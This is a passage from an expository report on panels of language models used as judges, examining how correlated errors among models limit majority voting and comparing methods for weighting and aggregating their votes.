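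|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| MATH-500 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| GPQA | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| AIME-2024 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| AIME-2025 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| **Mean** | **0.68** | **0.52** | **0.47** |

At the mean correlations, four samples from one model give 1.32 effective votes, and four models from different developers give 1.66. The difference is modest on average. It was largest on AIME-2024, where mixing models lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.41 and helped most. On AIME-2025, mixing lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.56 and helped little.

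Different models had less correlated errors than repeated samples from one model on all five question sets. The evidence that models from different developers have less correlated errors than different sizes of Qwen is much weaker. The mean correlation was lower for different developers because of two sets, especially AIME-2024, which has 30 problems. On GSM8K, GPQA and AIME-2025, the Qwen models' errors were slightly less correlated.

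### Why mixing helps less when there are few possible answers

As the calculation for nine members showed, wrong votes do less harm when they are spread over different answers. For weak members, this can decide whether voting helps or hurts. Suppose three models are each right on 40% of questions, independently. At least two of them are right on 35.2% of questions, and exactly one is right on 43.2%. If the two wrong answers always differ, one right answer produces a three-way tie, and choosing at random is right a third of the time. This adds 14.4%, so the panel is right on 49.6% of questions. On yes-or-no questions, wrong answers are always the same, so the panel is right on only 35.2%, compared with 40% for a single model.

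Liu's results broadly fit this pattern. The largest gains came from competition mathematics, where answers are open, while the gains were 2.6 points on GPQA and 2.4 on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro also left little to gain, because the oracle was only 5.1 points above self-consistency. On GPQA the oracle was 19.7 points above self-consistency, but agreement across models captured only about an eighth of that gap.

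The figures for these two sets may be unreliable. Liu describes GPQA as a multiple-choice test that a program marks by letter. But in one error that Liu lists, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, where the reference answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The models therefore seem to have answered at least some questions without being given answer options.

Liu's scores are also surprisingly low. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 85.0% on 200 MMLU-Pro questions, whereas Liu's panel of four, which included the same model, scored 45.8% on 1,000. Chance in the choice of questions can't explain the gap, but the prompt or the program that extracts answers might. An earlier version of Chen's extraction program misstated one model's accuracy by 26 points. Liu's results on multiple-choice questions are therefore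 weak evidence either way until someone repeats them.

### Solving a problem and judging an answer

The models on Liu's panel solve each problem themselves, without seeing the candidate answers or one another's work, and a program checks which answers match. The judges in Verga and colleagues' study instead grade answers written by other models. This difference limits in two ways what Liu's results imply for judging.

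First, all members of a grading panel read the same text, so a persuasive but mistaken passage can mislead several of them at once, whereas solvers share only the question. A court could partly copy the solvers by having each member write a ruling before seeing any draft or any other member's vote. The members would still all read the same briefs, because the briefs are part of the question the court must answer.

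Second, counting agreement requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers. For computer programs, Liu ran the models' code on the same inputs and counted programs with identical outputs as agreeing. There is no equivalent test for legal opinions, so a program can count only their outcomes, such as "affirm" or "reverse". With only two outcomes, the court loses the advantage that probably helped Liu's panel most on open mathematics problems.

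### Higher accuracy with a less informative split

A mixed panel can be right more often than a one-model panel even though its vote count is a worse guide to which verdicts to trust. Liu measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision had more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, agreement is no better than chance at separating right decisions from wrong ones. On AIME-2024, the mixed panels were more accurate than one-model panels with the same number of votes, but their AUROC was 0.10 to 0.13 lower.

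Liu describes the one-model panels as better calibrated. Strictly, a panel is calibrated if its level of agreement matches its accuracy. For example, verdicts with 75% agreement should be right 75% of the time. AUROC measures only how well agreement ranks verdicts by reliability, so a panel can have a high AUROC and still be overconfident, as GPT-4.1 was in Ding's study.

One likely reason for the difference is that members of a mixed panel vary in strength. If one model answers a mathematics problem four times, a split usually means that the problem is hard for that model, whereas a three-to-one split among four different models may only mean that the weakest one failed on a problem that was easy for the others.

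When different models agreed unanimously on mathematics problems, their answers were still almost always correct. Liu's panel of four agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems and was right on 99.5% of those. It also agreed on ten AIME-2024 problems and was right on all of them. Unanimity was less reliable on GPQA, where the panel agreed on only 26 questions and was wrong on six, and on MMLU-Pro, where about three in ten of its unanimous answers were wrong.

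### Against the strongest member

The panel loses much of its advantage when compared with its strongest member. Liu acknowledges that voting does not beat that member when the members differ greatly in ability. On a set of programming problems, for example, the four models solved between 81.1% and 93.3% on their own, and the panel solved 90.9%.

The effect of unequal members is easy to calculate for three voters on a yes-or-no question. Suppose the strongest is right with probability $a$, the other two are each right with probability $b$, and their errors are independent. The majority differs from the strongest member only when the other two both vote against it. This corrects an error with probability $(1-a)b^2$ and introduces one with probability $a(1-b)^2$. Voting therefore helps only if

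$$\frac{b}{1-b} > \sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

If the strongest of three models is right 90% of the time and the models' errors are independent, the other two must each be right more than 75% of the time for a majority vote to beat the strongest model alone. If they are each right 60% of the time, they correct the strongest model's errors on 3.6% of questions and outvote its correct answers on 14.4%, so the panel's accuracy is 79.2%. If they are each right 80% of the time, the panel's accuracy is 92.8%.

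Ma and Zhang (2026) tested this kind of comparison in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, using three models with published weights and 150 competition mathematics problems. Such problems should favour mixing models because wrong votes can split among many answers. With a majority vote over 16 samples, R1-8B (a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B) scored 69.6%, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 81.3% and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B 84.2%.

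Their procedure takes the majority answer from 16 votes by one model, then draws eight answers from a second model. The second model's answer replaces the first only if enough of the eight agree on it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the threshold is five of the eight and the second model is the stronger one.

| First model | Second model | Compared with the first model's 16 votes | Compared with the second model's 8 votes |
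|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | +7.1 | −1.3 |
| R1-8B | Qwen3-30B | +14.0 | −0.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | +4.7 | +2.0 |

All three combinations clearly improved on the first model. None clearly improved on the second model's own eight votes, even though the combination used 24 samples. The 2.0-point gain in the last row has a 95% interval from −0.4 to +4.7, so Ma and Zhang can't rule out a small benefit. Their rule also favours the first model's answer, so an ordinary majority vote among the three models might have done better or worse.

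Eight more samples from the first model almost never changed the answer. But when the model wrote eight programs to compute the answer and at least six agreed on one that differed from the vote, using the programs' answer instead raised accuracy by 2.6 points and never turned a right answer into a wrong one. A court could seldom use this check, because a dispute over a founding text offers little that a program could compute.

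An earlier study favored repeated sampling even more clearly. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each request and had another model merge them into one. When all six answers came from the best model, the merged answer won 65.7% of comparisons with a reference model's answers, compared with 59.1% when one answer came from each of six models. The models' individual scores varied widely, from 25.4% to 53.1%. Merging is not voting, but the explanation is similar, because replacing five of the best model's answers with weaker ones lowered quality more than the added variety raised it.

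Larger voting comparisons had similar results. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) formed every possible panel of two, three or four from a pool of 30 models. In every panel, some member was right on questions that the best member got wrong, but only 10.0% of the three-member panels beat their best member by voting. When the researchers chose the best member on separate questions, which removes the advantage of hindsight, the figure rose to 18.7%. Across all panel sizes, only 1.3% of panels beat their best member, partly because panels of two and four can tie.

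Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that a varied group of models beat repeated samples from one model when the models were matched in quality, but that combining models rarely beat the single best one. To beat the best model, a group would need a reliable signal of which model to trust on each question. Chen's main tests used questions whose answers a program could check. A court has no such answers to help it pick its best model, so comparing a mixed panel with an average or randomly chosen member, which favours the panel, may be closer to the court's actual situation.

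### Several versions of one model

One way to seek variety is to train the same model several times. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five versions of a small Qwen model that reads both images and text, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. They then compared a vote over answers drawn from all five versions with a vote over the same number of answers from the best version.

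Each method's score is the share of problems on which its estimated chance of a right answer cleared a threshold, averaged over a range of thresholds. With nine votes on 240 geometry problems, the five versions scored 0.612 and the best version alone scored 0.600. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.013 to +0.035, includes zero. On 184 problems from MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, the five versions scored 0.015 lower than the best one.

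Longer training on different problem sets gave the versions different strengths. Sending each problem to a suitable version then helped only at high thresholds, if at all, and only one of 36 comparisons showed a gain clearly above zero. Cakiroglu and colleagues did not test models from different developers, so their result does not count against a panel of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But it does suggest that a court would gain little from using several lightly retrained copies of one model.

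## Errors that different models have in common

Mixing models from different developers lowers the correlation between their errors, but the errors still overlap a lot. Kohli measured this overlap most closely, and other researchers have since studied it in newer models, larger pools and other kinds of task. Their combined results show how much the errors overlap, but much less about why.

### Nine judges compared with nine independent voters

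Kohli, a researcher at Apple, gave the same four sets of 1,000 questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. MNLI and SNLI contain the sentence pairs already described, which call for one of three labels. AlphaNLI describes two events and asks which of two explanations better fits what happened in between. For these three sets, Kohli drew equal shares of questions on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot. RewardBench, which has fixed reference answers, asks which of two replies to a user is better.

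The table compares the panel's accuracy with its accuracy in Kohli's simulation of independent voting, in which each judge kept its own error pattern at each of the three levels of human disagreement.

| Questions | Average error correlation | Effective votes among nine | Panel's accuracy | Accuracy of independent votes (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% |
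| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the three sets with human answers, the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the simulation. The gap is narrower where the judges are more accurate, since they have fewer errors to share, and this can make the problem look smaller than it is. On RewardBench the gap is only 6.8 points, but the panel was wrong on 7.3% of the questions, about fifteen times the 0.5% expected from independent voters. The panel also scored lower there than its best member, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 95.5%.

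The simulation treats questions as equally hard if people disagreed about them equally, but models may find different questions hard than people do. Kohli sorted the questions into ten levels instead of three, and 66% to 87% of the gap remained unexplained, depending on the dataset. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among questions with similar human disagreement, which produced an average correlation of only 0.060, compared with the measured 0.391. Neither check rules out that some questions are hard for every model for reasons that human disagreement doesn't reflect. In that case the models would still share errors, and a vote would not remove them.

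When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while Kohli estimates the rate for independent judges at about 0.02%. Of the 51 questions that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of questions that divided people most. All nine judges were wrong on about 11% of the questions in that third, compared with about 1.5% of the rest. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the people, so some of these "errors" are readings that a sizeable minority shared.

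The overlap hardly changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature to 0.5. The effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to the models reasoning in similar ways and so making the same mistakes, but the experiment did not compare their reasoning.

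### The comparison with human voters

Kohli estimated that a panel of people would have 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as the nine models. The estimate assumes that annotators are interchangeable, because Kohli simulated ten people per question by drawing each answer at random from the 100 that real people had given. This assumption is reasonable for a panel of strangers picked at random, but nine people with the same professional training could share habits that random draws miss, and might then have fewer effective votes.

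The comparison also favours people because the reference answer is their own most common answer. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading becomes the correct label, while models that agree on a different answer are marked wrong. Part of the twofold difference may therefore reflect models departing from ordinary human usage in the same direction, which would count against them even on questions where the human majority was careless.

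### Thirty-two judges and three ways of counting

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 models from ten developers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. They used the same three sets of questions with 100 human answers each. On right-or-wrong errors, the 32 judges had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI.

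These figures are no better than Kohli's, although the panel is more than three times as large. They imply average error correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, higher than Kohli found on each set. Only 42 of the 496 model pairs share a developer, too few to explain much of the increase. The newer panel was more accurate than Kohli's on SNLI (86.5%) and AlphaNLI (93.0%), but less accurate on MNLI (68.6%). It beat its best member only on SNLI, by 1.2 points.

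All 32 judges got the same 38 MNLI questions, 8 SNLI questions and 4 AlphaNLI questions wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect far fewer than one such question in each set. Li and colleagues point out that this clustering can also occur because some questions are harder than others, so the counts alone don't show that the models learned the same mistakes.

The picture changes when the question is how well the panel reproduces the spread of human opinion. Suppose that 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. If all 32 judges choose the most popular label, they make no error in the right-or-wrong sense. As an estimate of public opinion, though, their answer is poor, since it puts 100% on a view that 60% hold. Li and colleagues measure this by the squared difference between the judges' label shares and the people's, added over the labels and averaged over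 the questions:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l}\left(\bar p_{il} - h_{il}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar p_{il}$ is the share of judges who gave label $l$ to question $i$, and $h_{il}$ is the share of people who did. If $m$ randomly chosen people answered instead, their expected error would be $J/m$, where $J$ is the average of $1 - \sum_l h_{il}^2$ over the questions. The panel is therefore as accurate as $J/\mathcal{E}$ randomly chosen people.

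In the example, $J$ is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 0.54. The unanimous panel's error is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.26, so on this question the 32 judges are worth about 2.1 people. If 20 of them had chosen the first label and 12 the second, their error would have been 0.016 and they would have been worth 33 people. A panel that divides much as people do can therefore score better on this measure than a unanimous panel with the same majority verdict.

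Li and colleagues also counted how many different ways the judges depart from human opinion. To do this, they replaced the average correlation in the formula for effective votes with the average squared correlation and converted the result into an equivalent number of people. Squaring turns a correlation of 0.5 into 0.25, so this count is usually higher. They repeated all three calculations on 1,000 online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, using a partly different panel of 32 judges.

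| What the count compares | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong errors (effective votes) | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Accuracy in estimating the spread of opinion (equivalent people) | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Variety of departures from human opinion (equivalent people) | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

Panels with equal variety can differ in accuracy, as a small example from the paper shows. Four judges answer four yes-or-no questions on which people split evenly. In one panel, judges 1 and 2 always vote alike, and so do judges 3 and 4. In the other, judge 2 always votes against judge 1, and judge 4 always votes against judge 3. The squared correlations are the same in both panels, so their variety is too. But the second panel splits two to two every time, which matches human opinion exactly, while the first is unanimous on half the questions.

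The count based on right-or-wrong errors is the relevant one for a court's ruling, because the majority decides the verdict. The count based on spread of opinion matters if the court publishes its vote split to show how contested a question is. On the three language sets, a split among 32 models would be about as informative as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people. Li and colleagues calculate that 32 models already provide 94% to 96% of what an unlimited number of similar models could.

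### Whether different developers mean different errors

The three highest correlations in Kohli's panel were all between models from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). Given their error rates, a correlation of 0.603 means that Gemini was wrong on 74% of the questions Claude got wrong, although it was wrong on only 32% overall. The least correlated pair was Gemini and Llama 4 Scout (0.161). Scout was wrong on about 44% of the questions Gemini got wrong.

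Two pairs, one from OpenAI (0.437) and one from Meta (0.435), each consisted of models from the same developer. Their values were only slightly above the average of 0.389 for pairs from different developers. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number of votes was 1.93, compared with an average of 2.09 for all panels of seven. The most accurate judges tended to fail on the same hard questions, and this outweighed any benefit from representing each developer once.

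Li and colleagues also tested whether it helps to choose models from separate developers. They drew 2,000 random panels of nine from their 32 models, and another 2,000 with at most one model per developer. By their count of the variety of departures from human opinion, the typical panel with separate developers was worth 0.1 more people than the typical random panel on SNLI and AlphaNLI, and no more on MNLI. The number of developers on a panel is therefore a poor guide to how much its members' errors overlap. A court might still want separate developers for other reasons, such as preventing one company's models from holding several votes.

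### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It covers 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. Each model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions.

When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. HELM questions have four options, so models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, average agreement was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Agreement exceeded the random rate for 97.5% of pairs on HELM and for every pair on Hugging Face.

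A panel choosing between several remedies could therefore agree on a wrong one far more often than it would by chance. The measure is useful only for questions with more than two possible answers.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models contributes to their agreement on errors. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an underlying architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.6 points more often than two average models. The regression explained 34% of the differences between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, so other causes also contribute.

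On HELM, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Someone choosing a panel from developers' descriptions alone could include two models that answer almost identically, and would need to compare their answers on a common set of questions to find out.

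Shared errors can also affect decisions made by separate organizations. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score how well résumés matched job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some may have been poor candidates. Likewise, a party who appeals from one AI panel to another with different models may get a less independent review than the change of models suggests.

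Some of the errors that models share come from flaws in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions, and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test. Such flaws may also explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models make more similar errors. As models improve, flawed and misleading questions make up a larger share of those they get "wrong", so their remaining errors would coincide more even if the models were not becoming more alike.

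### Similar answers to open questions

The questions discussed so far have fixed options. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied requests with many acceptable responses and reported that models produce strikingly similar text, both when one model answers repeatedly and when different models answer. Its dataset contains about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and more than 31,000 human preference ratings.

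*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes three central results of the original Artificial Hivemind paper. That paper's best-known example is that responses to a request for a metaphor about time fall into two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed these responses in four ways, and all four analyses contradicted this description. They also argue that the original test of similarity was too easy to pass, because it compared responses to one prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, and answers to the same question naturally resemble one another more. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, although the original paper had concluded that the remedy must come from training.

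Schaeffer and colleagues do not settle whether models write alike, so the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they choose the same wrong option on tests. If they do write alike, a mixed panel would offer fewer distinct lines of reasoning as well as fewer independent votes, and its members would gain less from deliberating.

### False claims that a whole panel accepts

A panel often has to judge whether a statement is true without looking it up. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B) on this task. They took 300 true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made 300 false ones by changing a number, such as a year. They did the same with names. Each judge saw only the claim and had to accept or reject it.

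The correlation between the judges' mistaken acceptances was 0.402 for changed numbers and 0.368 for changed names. A majority of the judges accepted about 43% of the claims with false numbers and only 58% of the true ones, so the panel separated the two poorly. To leave out claims too obscure to check, Zhou and Lin separately examined the false claims that GPT-4o had rejected. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with changed numbers, 3.1 times the rate expected from independent errors. For changed names, unanimous acceptance was 18 times the expected rate, but this involved only about nine of 286 claims.

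A system that sends a case to a human whenever its judges disagree would never catch these errors. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trusted passage of evidence with each claim, the judges no longer unanimously accepted any false claims involving numbers or names. On 190 false scientific claims, unanimous acceptances fell from ten to none. The judges still made some individual errors on the same scientific claims, with a correlation of 0.247 when they saw the relevant sentences and 0.108 when they saw the whole abstract.

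Larger models did no better than small ones when given no evidence. A panel of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false scientific claims, while the panel of small models accepted ten. All six models are older than those a court would now use, and the claims are short factual statements, so these rates may not apply to current models or other kinds of claims.

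Trusted evidence corrects only the mistakes it bears on. Zhou and Lin also tested claims that contradicted themselves. A majority of the judges accepted about 1% of these claims without evidence and 14% with it, perhaps because the judges were now checking each claim against the passage and paid less attention to its internal logic. Giving every panel member the founding text and the case records should therefore help when a party misquotes a clause or misstates a date. It helps less when the members all know a clause's wording but misinterpret it in the same way.

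### Possible causes

Researchers usually attribute shared errors to overlapping training data, similar training methods or similar conventions about how to answer. The evidence for each is indirect, because none of these experiments changed one cause while holding the others fixed.

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so several models may lack the same fact or repeat the same popular mistake. Zhou and Lin's results fit this explanation, since the unanimous errors disappeared once the judges had the missing evidence. But they caution that adding evidence also changed the prompt and the task, so the result does not identify the cause. The studies of large pools cannot test the explanation directly either, because they compare models' answers, not their training texts.

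The best evidence that similar training and design lead to shared errors comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that models with the same architecture or developer agreed more on their errors. A shared architecture can also mean shared training data, since many models on Hugging Face are adapted from another developer's model. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on human feedback made a single model's answers less varied. That supports the idea that common training methods narrow the range of answers, but it doesn't show that different models narrow towards the same ones.

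**Shared conventions.** Models may share an interpretation of a task that differs from most people's. On the 51 MNLI questions that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the mistaken labels, although it was the right answer for only 16.5% of all the questions. The judges seem to count more things as contradictions than the human annotators did. This could matter to a court, because deciding whether a rule breaches a founding text resembles deciding whether two sentences contradict each other. No experiment has tested whether the tendency extends to legal texts.

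All nine judges also favoured the first answer on RewardBench, although the prompt told them not to, and Ansari and colleagues found that all eight of their judges preferred longer answers. These preferences are easier to correct than gaps in knowledge. Varying the order of the arguments and limiting the length of briefs would remove some of their effect. Order explains little of the correlation on MNLI, though, where there are no competing answers to order and reversing the labels made almost no difference.

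### Error correlations measured so far

The table lists error correlations from the main studies. Only Liu measured repeated samples from one model, models from one family and models from different developers on the same questions, so comparisons across a row are safer than comparisons down a column. Blank cells mean the study has no usable figure.

| Study and task | Repeated samples from one model | Models from one family or developer | Models from different developers |
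|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, misleading pairs of answers | 0.94–0.97 (Qwen3); 0.66–0.71 (MiniMax) | | |
| Liu, average of five question sets | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Kohli, MNLI sentence pairs | | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Kim and colleagues, scores for résumés | | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues, three sets with human answers | | | 0.43–0.49 |
| Zhou and Lin, false claims only | | | 0.26–0.40 |

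The studies also calculated their figures differently:

- Kohli's figures for one developer come from only two pairs of models. The RewardBench figures follow from the overall average and the reported gap of 0.109 between the two kinds of pair.
- Kim and colleagues correlated the errors in scores from 1 to 10, with the researchers' own ratings as the reference. The figures are regression estimates for models of average accuracy, and the difference between 0.67 and 0.65 could be due to chance.
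- The range for Li and colleagues follows from their effective votes and includes the few pairs from the same developer.
- Zhou and Lin's range covers false numbers, names and other attributes, and excludes errors on true claims.

Based on Liu's average correlations, nine samples from one model would have 1.40 effective votes, nine models from one family would have 1.74, and nine models from different developers would have 1.89. Correlations within Kohli's panel vary by more than the difference between any two of Liu's averages, so which models are chosen can matter more than whether they come from different developers.

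## Choosing the members and weighting their votes

Kohli's nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy on the MNLI sentence pairs, where independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli gave each judge one vote and did not choose the judges for how well their errors offset one another. Weighting the votes or choosing judges on that basis might recover some of the lost accuracy.

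### Weights based on measured accuracy

A plain majority gives the best and the worst member equal influence. A weighted vote gives member $j$ a weight $w_j$, adds up the weights behind each verdict and returns the verdict with the larger total. On yes-or-no questions, if the members' errors are independent and member $j$ is right with probability $p_j$, the best weights are

$$w_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

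A member that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one at 80% gets 1.39 and one at 60% gets 0.41. An earlier example had one judge at 90% and two at 60%, and their plain majority was right on 79.2% of questions. With these weights, the two weaker judges have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can't outvote the strong one, and the panel is right on 90% of questions. If the two weaker judges are instead at 80%, their combined weight is 2.77, so together they can outvote the strong one. The weighted vote is then the same as a plain majority and is right on 92.8% of questions.

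Weights make little difference when the members are about equally accurate. Kohli's nine judges ranged from 64.4% to 71.8% accuracy on MNLI, which gives log-odds weights between 0.59 and 0.93. With those weights, four judges could outvote five only if the four most accurate voted against the five least accurate, and then only barely. Kohli instead weighted each judge by its accuracy, which produces even more similar weights. Any five judges then outweigh the other four, so the weights matter only when a vote is tied, as happened on 11 of the 1,000 questions.

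### The Dawid-Skene method

Measuring accuracy requires reference answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each judge's error rates from the votes alone. It works in rounds:

1. Guess the right answer to every question, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out how often each judge gives each label when each answer is right.
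3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is on every question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The method assumes that judges err independently once the right answer is fixed. Suppose instead that judges A, B and C always vote alike and are right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, while D and E err independently and are each right on 80%. A, B and C always form a majority, so the first guess is their verdict. Measured against that guess, they appear to be right 100% of the time, and D and E only 56% (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). The next round therefore gives A, B and C all the influence, and the guesses never change. The panel stays at 60%, although D or E alone would reach 80%.

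Dawid-Skene also has to estimate many numbers. With three labels, each judge's error table contains six independent numbers, so a panel of nine has 54. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaced the tables with one sensitivity figure per judge and a set of thresholds for turning quality into a rating. On three benchmarks, this method matched or beat Dawid-Skene, and its advantage grew as the number of items fell towards a few hundred.

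### How much of the gap these methods closed

Kohli compared four ways of counting the same votes: a plain majority, Dawid-Skene, and two kinds of weights, one of them based on correlation. The correlation-based weights borrow a method investors use to avoid holding too many assets that rise and fall together, so a judge that tends to be wrong when many others are wrong gets less weight. Both kinds of weights need reference answers, which the other two rules do not, and Kohli tested them on questions that were not used to set them.

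| Accuracy (%) | Plain majority | Dawid-Skene | Accuracy weights | Correlation-based weights | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The best result from a stable method was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid-Skene gained 0.8 points, closing about 11% of the 7.6-point gap to independent voting. On MNLI, Dawid-Skene did worse than a plain majority, which Kohli attributes to misjudged error rates among highly correlated judges. The correlation-based weights closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, so Kohli calls them unstable.

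Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel with about 2.2 effective votes. The experiments show only that the three methods tested did not. A counting rule can also use information that the effective number of votes leaves out, such as which members agreed with each other.

### Counting rules that allow for dependence

The accuracy a better voting rule can recover depends on which members share their errors. Suppose nine judges are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and four of them always vote alike while the other five err independently. A plain majority is right on 74.9% of questions, because the block of four needs only one more vote to win. Counting the block as a single vote raises this to 83.7%. If every pair among the nine is equally correlated, reweighting can't help, because there is no reason to give any member more weight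 than another.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found in practice that the better voting method depended on whether errors were shared by most judges or concentrated in a smaller group. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate the dependence from the votes. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, gives every pair of elements a number for how strongly they tend to align. Here the elements are votes. If $J_j$ is judge $j$'s vote (0 or 1) and $y$ is the right answer, the probability of a set of votes is

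$$P(J \mid y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Big)$$

The number $h_j^{(y)}$ sets how readily judge $j$ votes 1 when the right answer is $y$. A positive $W_{jk}^{(y)}$ means that judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote 1 together. If the $W$ values are the same for both answers, they cancel in the comparison of the two probabilities, and the best rule is again a weighted vote. If they differ, the best rule also depends on pairs of votes.

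Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrated this at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) with three judges, two of which tend to agree when the right answer is 0 and disagree when it is 1. The figures below are invented to fit that pattern.

| Votes of judges 2 and 3 | When the right answer is 0 | When the right answer is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote 0 | 60% | 1% |
| Both vote 1 | 30% | 25% |
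| They differ | 10% | 74% |

Judge 1 is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Suppose judge 1 votes 0 and judges 2 and 3 both vote 1. The majority verdict is 1, but if both answers are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the answer is 0 is 74%. This is because judges 2 and 3 both vote 1 slightly more often when the answer is 0 (30% of the time) than when it is 1 (25%), while judge 1 votes 0 70% of the time when the answer is 0 and 30% of the time when it is 1. A rule that used each judge's true error rate but assumed the judges were independent would also pick 1.

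The preprint tested six judges on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct. Software estimated the models' values without reference answers, using the same kind of rounds as Dawid-Skene.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain majority | Weighted majority | Ising, same $W$ for both answers | Ising, separate $W$ |
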